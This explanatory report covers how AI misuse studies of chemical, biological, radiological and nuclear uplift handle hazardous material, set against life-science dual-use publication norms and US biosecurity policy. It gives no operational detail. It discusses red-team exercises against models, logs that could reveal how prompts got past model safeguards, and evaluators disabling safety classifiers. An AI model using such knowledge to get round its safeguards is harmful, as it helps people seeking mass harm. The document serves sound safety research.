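# How Published AI Misuse Studies Handle Weapons-Relevant Content

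## Where hazardous material arises in an AI misuse study

AI misuse studies test whether an AI system would make it easier for someone to deliberately cause large-scale harm. Most examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and deal with attacks on computer systems or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The companies that build the most capable models run many of these studies, because several have published safety frameworks that commit them to such testing. Government institutes, non-profit laboratories and university groups run others.

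To test whether a model can help an attacker, researchers have to imagine an attack, describe parts of it in prompts, and keep the model's replies. The prompts and replies might be useful to a real attacker, but the researchers still have to publish enough for other people to believe the result.

### Three kinds of study

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) sorted the tests that developers were using at the time into automated tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. Later work fits that division fairly well.

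A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key, which researchers can easily run on each new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known example, covers the troubleshooting of laboratory work with viruses, and each question asks the test-taker to pick out all the true statements from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original 2025 test outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. Such a score doesn't show what a person without training could do with the model's answers.

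In a red-team exercise, people play attackers and try to get harmful help from a system. Pannu and colleagues list one by Google DeepMind, in which testers asked a model 50 adversarial questions on each of three subjects (biological, radiological and nuclear information) and specialists judged the answers. Such an exercise can reveal a dangerous reply, but researchers cannot say how much the model added unless someone also attempts the same thing using only web search.

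An uplift study compares people who work with an AI system to people who attempt the same task with only ordinary tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% to 55.3%, but the gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real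 effect. The researchers estimated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The labels overlap in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes its 527 participants as red teams, but some formed a control group that worked without the model, so it is an uplift study in the sense used here.

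### Information hazard and attention hazard

The vocabulary for this danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, if the person who hears it can work out the rest. Drawing attention to a potent idea or fact can also raise the risk, even if it has been in the open literature for years, and Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

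Bostrom argues that drawing attention to public information can still help someone planning harm, because they face a search problem. There are countless ways to do harm, and anyone who narrows the list makes the search easier. The better defenders become at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Misuse studies are organised searches for such weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues classify their own main result, that people with little biology training can match experts on some tests with an AI's help, as an attention hazard. They published it anyway, in aggregate form and without operational detail, because they judged that concealing it would hold back the people who design safeguards.

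Deleting every instruction from a manuscript deals with the data hazard but may leave the attention hazard untouched. Deletion is also hazardous because, by Bostrom's reasoning, an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable.

### Following the material through one study

Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, described their procedure in enough detail to show where sensitive material arises. They had non-experts write attack plans in all four CBRN domains. Some participants had a web search engine, some had an unreleased language model, and some planned with the search engine on one day and revised with the model on another. Sixty-seven specialists then graded the plans without knowing which came from people with AI access.

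The first sensitive document was the threat model, which existed before any participant arrived. A threat model describes who might attack, by what route and with what help. Here it consisted of a scenario for each domain, with a target, a harmful material, a budget and a goal, plus about a page on the imagined attacker's life and motives. The participants needed this much detail so that the researchers could compare their plans. But every choice in a scenario records what specialists consider plausible, which is information an adversary lacks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* recommends a risk model that is explicit but abstract. Its example is a lone actor with little skill and limited resources who wants to cause a public disturbance. This names no material but is specific enough to decide what counts as help.

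Hazardous material can also arise in a study's tasks and questions. A March 2024 survey by Pannu and colleagues reported that OpenAI had worked with biosecurity experts on concrete research tasks for each of five stages of making a biological threat, and had kept the tasks private partly because of information hazards. An answer key is usually more sensitive than its question, because the question may hint at what matters and the key confirms it. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did.

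The next source of hazardous material is the participants' conversations with the model. In Gupta and colleagues' study, participants held 6,829 conversations, totaling 27,766 prompts and replies. The replies are the obvious concern, since the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain. The prompts need the same care because they show which wording got an answer. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI access gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. A complete log from such an experiment could show readers how to get past those safeguards.

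The finished plans would probably do the most harm if they leaked. Judging by the group sizes in the paper, Gupta and colleagues collected about 700, and roughly half came from people who had used only a search engine. The plans can therefore be dangerous even if a study finds that the model provides no uplift. Facilitators checked every plan for completeness and four to six specialists graded each one, which means many people had access to the material before anyone considered publication.

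Grading can also produce hazardous material. A general rubric that has graders score accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale reveals nothing hazardous, and Gupta and colleagues published theirs. A rubric that lists the correct steps for a particular task amounts to a protocol. Graders' comments can be as hazardous, because explaining why a plan would fail shows how to fix it. Gupta and colleagues told their graders not to supply missing details or identify which steps were wrong, only to lower the score for such faults. Whatever the reason for it, this instruction keeps a corrected plan from being written down.

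Scores are often safe to publish, but they can be hazardous when they single out a model, a domain or a step in the chain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, advises evaluators to generally name the models they tested, but to avoid drawing attention to one that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly safeguarded. Gupta and colleagues did not name their model. They did report that the clearest signal came from the radiological domain, and added that developers had since retrained the model, updated its content filter and confirmed in a second test that it no longer crossed the study's thresholds.

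The last item, how evaluators draw out a model's full ability, is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary method. Evaluators have to remove whatever holds the model back, and they often add tools or extra training. Hong and colleagues, for example, used models with the safety classifiers, the programs that screen a chatbot's traffic for dangerous content, switched off. Readers need to know this because a low score from a restricted model means little, but the details would also help an attacker. Pannu and colleagues describe a biological model whose developers left a sensitive category of data out of its training as a precaution. Within weeks, other scientists had put such data back with some further training. Contributors to the Frontier Model Forum's brief could not agree on how much to disclose. Many wanted such enhancements made public, but the brief settles for disclosure among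 trusted experts, with perhaps a public figure for the hours of effort.

### What the readers need

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, while Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in who finished the laboratory work. Readers need a description of the tasks to resolve most of this conflict. Zhang's study set problems on a screen, while Hong's required manual skill.

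Even within a single paper, a detail that lets a sceptic check a claim may also save an attacker some time. On one of their eight test sets, Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from AI (scores of 0.534 with it and 0.582 without). They suspect this happened because they had given every participant the key published article, which turned a search into a reading exercise. That explanation is plausible, and readers can assess it only because the paper describes the set-up. Had Zhang and colleagues also given the article's title, they would have pointed an attacker to the same document.

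Too little detail is also a problem. The policy that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had in force in early 2024 called for expert discussion if a model made people without expertise more than 25% more accurate on a set of weapons-relevant questions than Google alone did. The company had not published the questions, as Pannu and colleagues observe, so outsiders could not tell whether a 25% improvement on them was large.

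People who want to check such claims need different information. Members of the public need to judge whether a claim is believable, and the study's design, the participants' background, the overall result and an honest list of limitations help a great deal with that. Other researchers need detailed methods so they can repeat the study or compare it with theirs. Governments have to decide whether to act, so the size of the effect and the nature of the threat matter more to them than the statistics. The developer, who can fix the weakness, needs to know exactly what it is, down to the prompt. One document cannot serve all four groups well, so the Forum's brief sorts information into tiers by reader.

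### Against a single scale from openness to secrecy

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that most biological knowledge could be used for both benefit and harm to some degree, and that most new findings add a little to what is already public. They conclude that there is no clear line between what to publish and what to withhold, and that the decision is not a simple trade-off between scientific progress and safety.

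The hazard also depends on who might misuse the information. If the plausible attackers are few and sophisticated, an easily discovered fact can circulate widely, since they already know it or soon will. If they are many and unskilled, publishing the same fact may enable many of them to do something they otherwise could not. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) take a similar view in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, arguing that publication most helps attackers who can apply a finding but could not make it themselves.

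Both openness and secrecy can also backfire. Lewis and colleagues cite the Geneva protocols as an example of openness doing so, because the public repudiation of biological weapons persuaded Japan that the Western powers thought such weapons useful. Their example for secrecy is a team that withheld the genetic sequence of a newly identified toxin because no antitoxin yet existed for it. The restriction also reduced the number of groups able to develop one, and it delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed. When other laboratories did receive the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins.

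One proposal is to estimate how much a piece of information would help bad actors and defenders, then choose the form of release that leaves bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. This allows intermediate choices, such as checking who gets access. It also draws attention to the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project, which may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result.

Lewis and colleagues counted technical jargon and unwritten craft knowledge among the barriers that protect published biology, but warned that neither might last. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that an AI system can help a novice get past much of the jargon, while Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that craft knowledge was still a barrier in mid-2025. If so, writing for specialists offers less protection today than Lewis and colleagues could assume, and methods sections deserve a more suspicious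 reading than they once did.

### How biology, chemistry and cyber differ

Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers also depends on the weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosing a software flaw after it has been repaired tends to favour the defence, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks, automatic updates deliver it to users, and attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Biology lacks most of these features. Some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, protection cannot reach people as quickly as a software update, and nobody can recall a published method once people have copied it. Published chemistry is just as permanent, but a chemical does not multiply after release, so the harm depends on the quantity. There is also little evidence on chemistry. Of the ten earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues tabulate, nine deal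 only or mainly with biology. A weakness in an AI model resembles a software flaw as long as the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can change it there. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot repair them all, just as a journal cannot recall a published method.

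## Norms taken from dual-use research in the life sciences

Biologists were arguing about publishing risky methods, which can't be withdrawn once they are out, long before anyone tested a chatbot for misuse. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mouse virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. The virus is related to smallpox, so readers asked whether a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. As Lewis and colleagues recount, the Australian government defended publication by asking what would happen if another laboratory made a similar change without foreseeing the result. Other scientists at the researchers' institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have tried the experiment. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

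People who publish AI misuse studies run into the same disagreements, and most of the rules they borrow come from the debate that followed.

### The editors' statement and the Fink report

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, some American politicians and scientists asked whether journals were helping terrorists. In January 2003 the US National Academy of Sciences hosted a one-day workshop on the question, and a smaller group, mostly journal editors and scientists, met the next day to work out an answer. Thirty-two people, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, signed the resulting *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003).

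The statement's signatories committed themselves to publishing papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work, because biodefence also depends on findings that someone has checked. They accepted that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. Nearly all of them believed that some information was too dangerous to publish, but they admitted that they could not yet define or list it, so an editor who follows the statement must rely mostly on judgement. The statement was voluntary and covered only finished papers.

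The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink, identified seven classes of "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change the range of hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The committee said that informed scientists should discuss such work before it is done or, if it has already been done, before it is published in full.

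The committee wanted to use the existing review system. About 400 American institutions had biosafety committees, which reviewed genetic engineering experiments. Researchers would add an answer to the form they already filled in, stating whether their project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would settle most cases and send the difficult ones to a national advisory committee and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The proposal called for review this early because scientists share results with colleagues and at conferences well before they submit a paper.

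On publication, however, the committee argued that scientists and journals should police themselves and that the government should not create a vague category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It thought such a category would deter researchers from defensive work, and judged this a greater danger than the occasional publication of something harmful. It endorsed a 1985 presidential directive under which fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible and the government classifies the exceptions. The committee acknowledged that its seven classes of experiments covered only microbes and would have to expand, and that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted similar ones.

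### The advisory board's guidance on communication

The Fink committee also asked for a standing body of scientists and security experts, and the US government created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board proposed defining dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The words "reasonably" and "directly" do the most to limit this definition, since almost any finding in biology could indirectly help someone do harm.

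In the same 2007 report, the board advised scientists to think throughout a project about how to communicate such research, and gave them questions to ask about the risks and benefits of releasing a result. Depending on their answers, scientists might publish a paper unchanged, add context that explains its value to public health, remove some details, wait until a countermeasure exists, or give the full version only to selected readers. The board expected severe restrictions to be rare.

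This guidance is more useful to a researcher than the editors' choice between modifying a paper and rejecting it. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for AI safety evaluations, for example, are a detailed answer to the board's question about circulation. But the board assumed that someone could run a restricted channel when a paper needed one, and four years later it found that no one could.

### Bird flu and the failure of redaction

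In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread between mammals. H5N1 did not pass reliably from person to person, but Lewis and colleagues cite 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, of which 454 were fatal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

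The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Lewis and colleagues overstate this when they write that the board advised against publication. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011. It also promised to find a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

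In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought flu specialists together in Geneva to discuss the papers. They concluded that redaction was unworkable, because nobody could quickly build a system for deciding who should receive the missing details in dozens of countries with different laws. They preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

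The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the viruses. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government had required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript, which he obtained in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

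Redaction might have worked in this case if the review had started earlier and only a small number of people had needed the full text. The episode therefore doesn't prove, as some people claim, that redaction doesn't work. The board gave its first advice after both groups had finished their experiments and written their papers, and after Fouchier had described his result in public, so the general idea was already public. Health agencies also had a strong reason to see the details, because they wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses, but there was no channel for giving them that information.

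The public row also created an attention hazard, and Lewis and colleagues add that such rows reward scientists who enjoy notoriety or citations. The eighteen people who voted 12–6 had all read the same manuscript, so a study that reports only that "experts reviewed" it may be leaving out similar disagreement. Writing several years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the underlying dispute largely unresolved.

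### The botulinum sequence

Lewis and colleagues' example of secrecy backfiring dates from 2013, when a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. The team claimed that its gene differed substantially from those of the seven known types, and that the antitoxins against those types did not neutralise the new toxin. The journal agreed to publish the report without the usual deposit of the genetic sequence in a public database.

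This kept most other laboratories from checking the claims or working on an antitoxin. Those that eventually obtained the organism found that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Their results appeared in print in 2016. For more than two years, public-health officials had to plan for a threat that existing medical supplies could meet.

Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary by Paul Keim, published with the later results, that went further. Keim accepted that scientists should identify and reduce dual-use risks, but thought it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Lewis and colleagues don't accuse the team of this, and say it was trying to act responsibly. They conclude that when nobody knows how dangerous something is, caution makes sense, but information that would settle the question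 becomes very valuable. In this case, the sequence was hazardous if the team was right, but it was also the quickest way to find out that the team was wrong.

### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The US government issued its first policy on DURC on 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB met to reconsider the flu papers. Agencies had to review research they funded if it both involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and fell into one of seven kinds of experiment, much like those in the Fink report. A 2014 policy gave universities and other funded institutions the same duty. Lewis and colleagues observe that it is easy to imagine hazardous work that meets only one of these two conditions.

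Later in 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses while it considered stricter rules. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review proposed experiments that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. According to Reason (2025), an American magazine, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments.

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined these rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered DURC, with a longer list of agents than before, and Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. A scientist who thought a project might fall into either category would take it to an institutional review entity, a committee at the university or company, before NIH released any money. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

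On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update*, from the same week, withdrew the agency's instructions for the 2024 policy and said NIH would no longer accept applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out that the activities in the order resembled the older DURC outcomes. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

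The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and drops DURC as a category. The government describes the change as a move from lists to risk. The policy has no list of agents and can apply to any microbe or toxin, but it does list seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. The government will not fund research that seeks or is substantially likely to produce one of these outcomes if the result could have serious consequences for society. Research that might produce one by accident needs a favourable recommendation from a new independent review body. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) remarks in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven were already in the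 Fink report. The Fink committee wanted scientists to discuss such experiments, whereas the new policy denies federal money for them. Wain-Hobson counts the bird flu work of 2011 among the experiments the policy rules out.

The serious consequences that trigger the policy "could include an information hazard", so Bostrom's term now appears in US research rules. A scientist's plan for reducing risk can include warning a journal before submitting the manuscript. The government suggests that editors consider stricter review than usual for sensitive papers, but journals remain free to decide how to handle them. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says in its summary of the policy (2026) that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

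As of early October 2026, much of this has yet to be implemented. Counting from 20 July, agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their own committees. The agencies' detailed guidance is due on either 17 November or in mid-January, because the policy contains both a 120-day and a 180-day limit. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day limit and keeps potential gain-of-function work on hold until NIH's own requirements are ready. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 therefore remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

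The critics quoted there include people who favour regulation. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such experiments, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, said its purpose was to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. The Fink committee had warned in 2004 that vague categories would have that effect. A list misses whatever its authors did not foresee, but a scientist can at least tell whether an experiment is on it.

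### The WHO framework and the pathogen-data proposal

US policy binds only those who accept US federal funding. The WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, published in September 2022, is broader. It covers accidents, theft and deliberate misuse together, and addresses governments, funders, universities, publishers and individual scientists. The WHO cannot enforce it. It is most useful to countries and institutions without their own policy, which can adapt its common principles and practical tools. An AI developer outside the United States could adopt its vocabulary and division of responsibilities, but the framework sets no threshold for deciding whether to publish a particular result.

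More than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal, published in *Science* in February 2026, to control access to a narrow band of new pathogen data, Newsmax reported. The rules would be modeled on those that already protect health records. Scientists could still use the data but would have to identify themselves, and most biological data would stay open. The researchers who wrote the proposal fear that future AI models trained on sensitive virology data could make misuse easier, but they don't think today's consumer chatbots can design pathogens.

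Some developers of biological AI models voluntarily leave virus data out of training. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told a 2025 workshop, described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), that the company had removed millions of viral sequences from one protein model's training data. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks that matter to vaccine researchers. This precaution doesn't last if anyone can download the missing data and add them back, as happened in the case Pannu and colleagues described. Pannu, who also co-wrote the *Science* proposal, accepts that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose a real risk. The proposal therefore depends on a list that nobody has written, as the editors' statement did in 2003. Unlike the redaction of the flu papers, however, it could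 use controlled-access systems that governments already run for personal data and could adapt before a crisis.

### What carries over to AI studies

Of the life-sciences norms, early review carries over best to AI misuse studies. The flu dispute showed what happens when review waits for a manuscript, and AI researchers have less excuse for waiting than biologists do. The Australian mouse researchers did not set out to defeat a vaccine, whereas Gupta and colleagues knew from the start that they would end up with hundreds of attack plans. Researchers in that position can decide in advance who will hold the plans, when to destroy them, and what to publish if the model turns out to help. Deciding what to publish before the results are in also matters because a developer might be tempted to publish a reassuring result in full and an alarming one in outline, a temptation academic biologists rarely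 face.

Weighing benefit against harm also carries over to AI misuse studies, but different people need the details. Laboratories worldwide could have used the exact changes in the flu viruses, which is why restricted distribution was so hard to arrange. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, researchers can send the developer the dangerous prompts privately, with little loss of safety to the public. The case for private disclosure is much weaker for a model that anyone can download.

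Withholding details still prevents other scientists from checking the claim, as it did with the botulinum sequence. A finding that a model gives dangerous help may be wrong, just as the finding that antitoxins would fail was wrong, and so may a finding that it gives none. In biology, the remedy was to give other laboratories the organism. An AI developer could likewise let an outside team run the unpublished questions or regrade a sample of the unpublished plans. Keim's warning about commercial motives applies more strongly here, because a developer that withholds details for safety reasons also withholds them from competitors and critics.

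The NSABB's questions about content, timing and circulation apply almost unchanged to AI misuse studies. Gupta and colleagues left out the name of the model (content) and could report that developers had already retrained it (timing). The board's guidance doesn't cover how to settle disagreements, though. At the 2025 workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, described the review of a report his company had written with Microsoft on weaknesses in DNA screening. Reviewers' opinions varied widely and seemed to depend on their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because publication waited until everyone was satisfied. Diggans concluded that the field needs formal norms for what counts as a significant information hazard. Some researchers have since tried scoring schemes.

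### What does not carry over

The US policies have worked mainly through federal money. A scientist who breaks the 2026 policy can lose federal grants in the life sciences for up to five years. That would end many academic careers but have little effect on an AI company that pays for its own tests. The government only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and says that Congress would have to act to stop dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere.

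The 2026 policy's subject matter doesn't fit AI misuse studies either. Except for work involving "entities of concern", such as institutions in certain foreign countries, it does not prohibit purely computational research, even using software to design a new biological agent. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A university that ran a laboratory uplift study would have to check it against the policy's seven outcomes, and a study with harmless tasks would pass easily. But if the same university collected several hundred written attack plans, the study would fall well outside the definition, because its participants would not have enhanced any agent. The policy mentions information hazards, but they count only if the research also involves a biological agent and one of the seven outcomes. For now, the government has promised a group to monitor the overlap between AI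 and biology. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have proposed in *Nature* that DURC policies reflect the risks from AI.

Lists of experiments would be a poor guide even if the law applied. They describe what a scientist does to a microbe, while an AI misuse study is more likely to produce advice on planning, acquiring materials or fixing a failed procedure. They also leave out chemical, radiological and cyber attacks. An evaluator can still use the seven outcomes to flag test questions that need a second look. Lewis and colleagues similarly treat such lists as prompts for caution and warn that risky work may fall outside them. The 2026 policy's definition of "has the potential" may be more helpful. Research has the potential for an outcome if specialists would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, not merely consider it technically possible. An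 AI evaluator could ask reviewers the same thing when deciding whether a model's answer matters.

Under the 2026 policy, an institution that proposes potentially dangerous work must have a review committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and must protect the sensitive material they see, for example with non-disclosure agreements. Universities have run similar committees for decades, but private AI developers have no equivalent duty, and their own safety staff work for the company whose product is being tested. A developer could appoint outside specialists on the same terms, but the timetable would be harder to copy. The new federal review body aims to answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and a developer testing a model shortly before release may not be willing to wait that long.

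Journals are also a weak last safeguard. The editors' statement and the Fink report relied on them because in 2004 scientists needed journals to reach an audience. Developers of AI tools often post results on their own websites or as preprints, papers released before peer review. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the 2025 workshop that many of them "don't care about publications" and avoid the process altogether. Funders might have more influence. The Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, asks governments, foundations and venture investors to review biosecurity risks before they pay for research. It could reach private work that federal conditions miss, as long as the researchers depend on outside funding.

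## Choosing harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

The published laboratory uplift trials use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills as dangerous ones. This first design choice determines much of what researchers can publish, because reviewers have far less to cut from a paper if the participants never handled anything dangerous.

Safety alone would require harmless tasks, since the participants are beginners, but there is also a legal reason to use them. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 article in Hindustan Times, making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The article describes a Microsoft team that tested the screening of DNA orders with sequences it had designed on a computer. The team never made the sequences, after being warned that doing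 so might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

Researchers can also ask people to plan the dangerous act on paper, which allows a study to address the real weapon. The AI developer Reflection, for example, asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that such an exercise does not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting or whether the plans would work. A harmless laboratory task tests practical skill on a substitute, so its value depends on how closely the substitute matches the real work.

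### From a threat model to a task

Matching a harmless task to a dangerous one starts with the threat model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study by Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends deriving the measure of success from that model. In its example of a lone, unskilled attacker, the right measure may be simply whether a participant finishes the procedure within a set time. If the attacker would need a certain amount of a toxin, researchers could measure how much of a harmless compound a participant produces.

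The next step is to split the dangerous activity into skills. Hong and colleagues modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, which they divided into handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive and uncontaminated, joining pieces of DNA, getting cells to produce virus particles, and measuring genetic material. Some of these skills are mostly manual, while joining DNA also requires a good deal of computer work.

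Researchers then look for harmless materials that take the same skills to handle. Hong and colleagues used cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, along with bacteria and a viral vector that don't cause disease. They also kept the tasks from building on one another. For the virus task, they supplied ready-made DNA instead of using what participants had assembled, and the final measurement used an unrelated, non-hazardous transcript. A participant could therefore complete all five tasks without building a virus from scratch.

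Romero-Severson and colleagues set a strict standard for "harmless". Because beginners make mistakes, a task should remain safe even if they make a probable one. A procedure with two safe substances that become dangerous when combined fails this standard, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

Safety is the first of their five requirements for a good task. The second, which they call resolution, is that very few people can finish the task without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, the AI group has little room to do better. The task should also represent something the imagined attacker would do, and it should be divided into parts so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Finally, the researchers should be able to score it with an instrument instead of relying on an observer's opinion.

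The requirements for a stand-in task can conflict, because the most representative task may be unsafe and a safe, common procedure may be too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues suspect that finding a task which is both representative and hard enough would take an immense number of trial runs. They suggest starting with a procedure that fits the threat model and making it harder by limiting the time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples.

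Specialists should then confirm the match. They can judge fairly easily whether the dangerous procedure needs each skill on the list, but it is harder to tell whether a skill is missing. A missing skill would do more damage to the study than an unnecessary one. Researchers can also have trained people attempt the task. If a competent biologist struggles with it, the difficulty probably comes from the set-up.

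Neither study gives much evidence of how well its harmless tasks represent dangerous ones. At Los Alamos, a technician checked that the procedure worked with the supplied materials, but the paper reports no outside judgement of how well it represented anything dangerous. Hong and colleagues ran pilots and consulted an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts on the design, but they don't report what the board thought of the match. In both cases, readers have to judge the match from the task descriptions.

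### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The task was to put a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into ordinary laboratory bacteria and get them to make the protein. The task took about three days, and everyone had two attempts. An instrument then tested for the protein.

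On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group finished all three days. After the second, the totals were three and four. The paper's text lists one person in the internet group as finishing on the second attempt and its table lists two, but both give a total of three, which requires two. The instrument confirmed the protein for two people in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group. With five people in each group, one person's bad day could produce a gap of that size, and the researchers say the study was too small for statistical conclusions. Specialists also helped participants who were stuck, so the procedure looks easier than it would be for someone working alone.

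In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the researchers had expected beginners to prefer spoken and visual help, but the volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The choice of equipment therefore affects how well a harmless task stands in for a dangerous one. If the laboratory has machines the imagined attacker wouldn't have, or lacks machines the attacker would have, the model may make different mistakes.

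Romero-Severson and colleagues published nearly everything about the task, down to a supplier's catalogue number and each participant's result on each day, but not the participants' conversations with ChatGPT. They justify the task in little more than a sentence, calling it a "reasonable proxy for procedures that could be useful to a malicious actor", and name no such procedure. The claim is easy to accept because so much of biology uses this technique, but for the same reason, success at the task is weak evidence about any particular weapon.

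### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues, most of them at Active Site, a non-profit laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designed a much larger test. Their 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before random assignment. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each.

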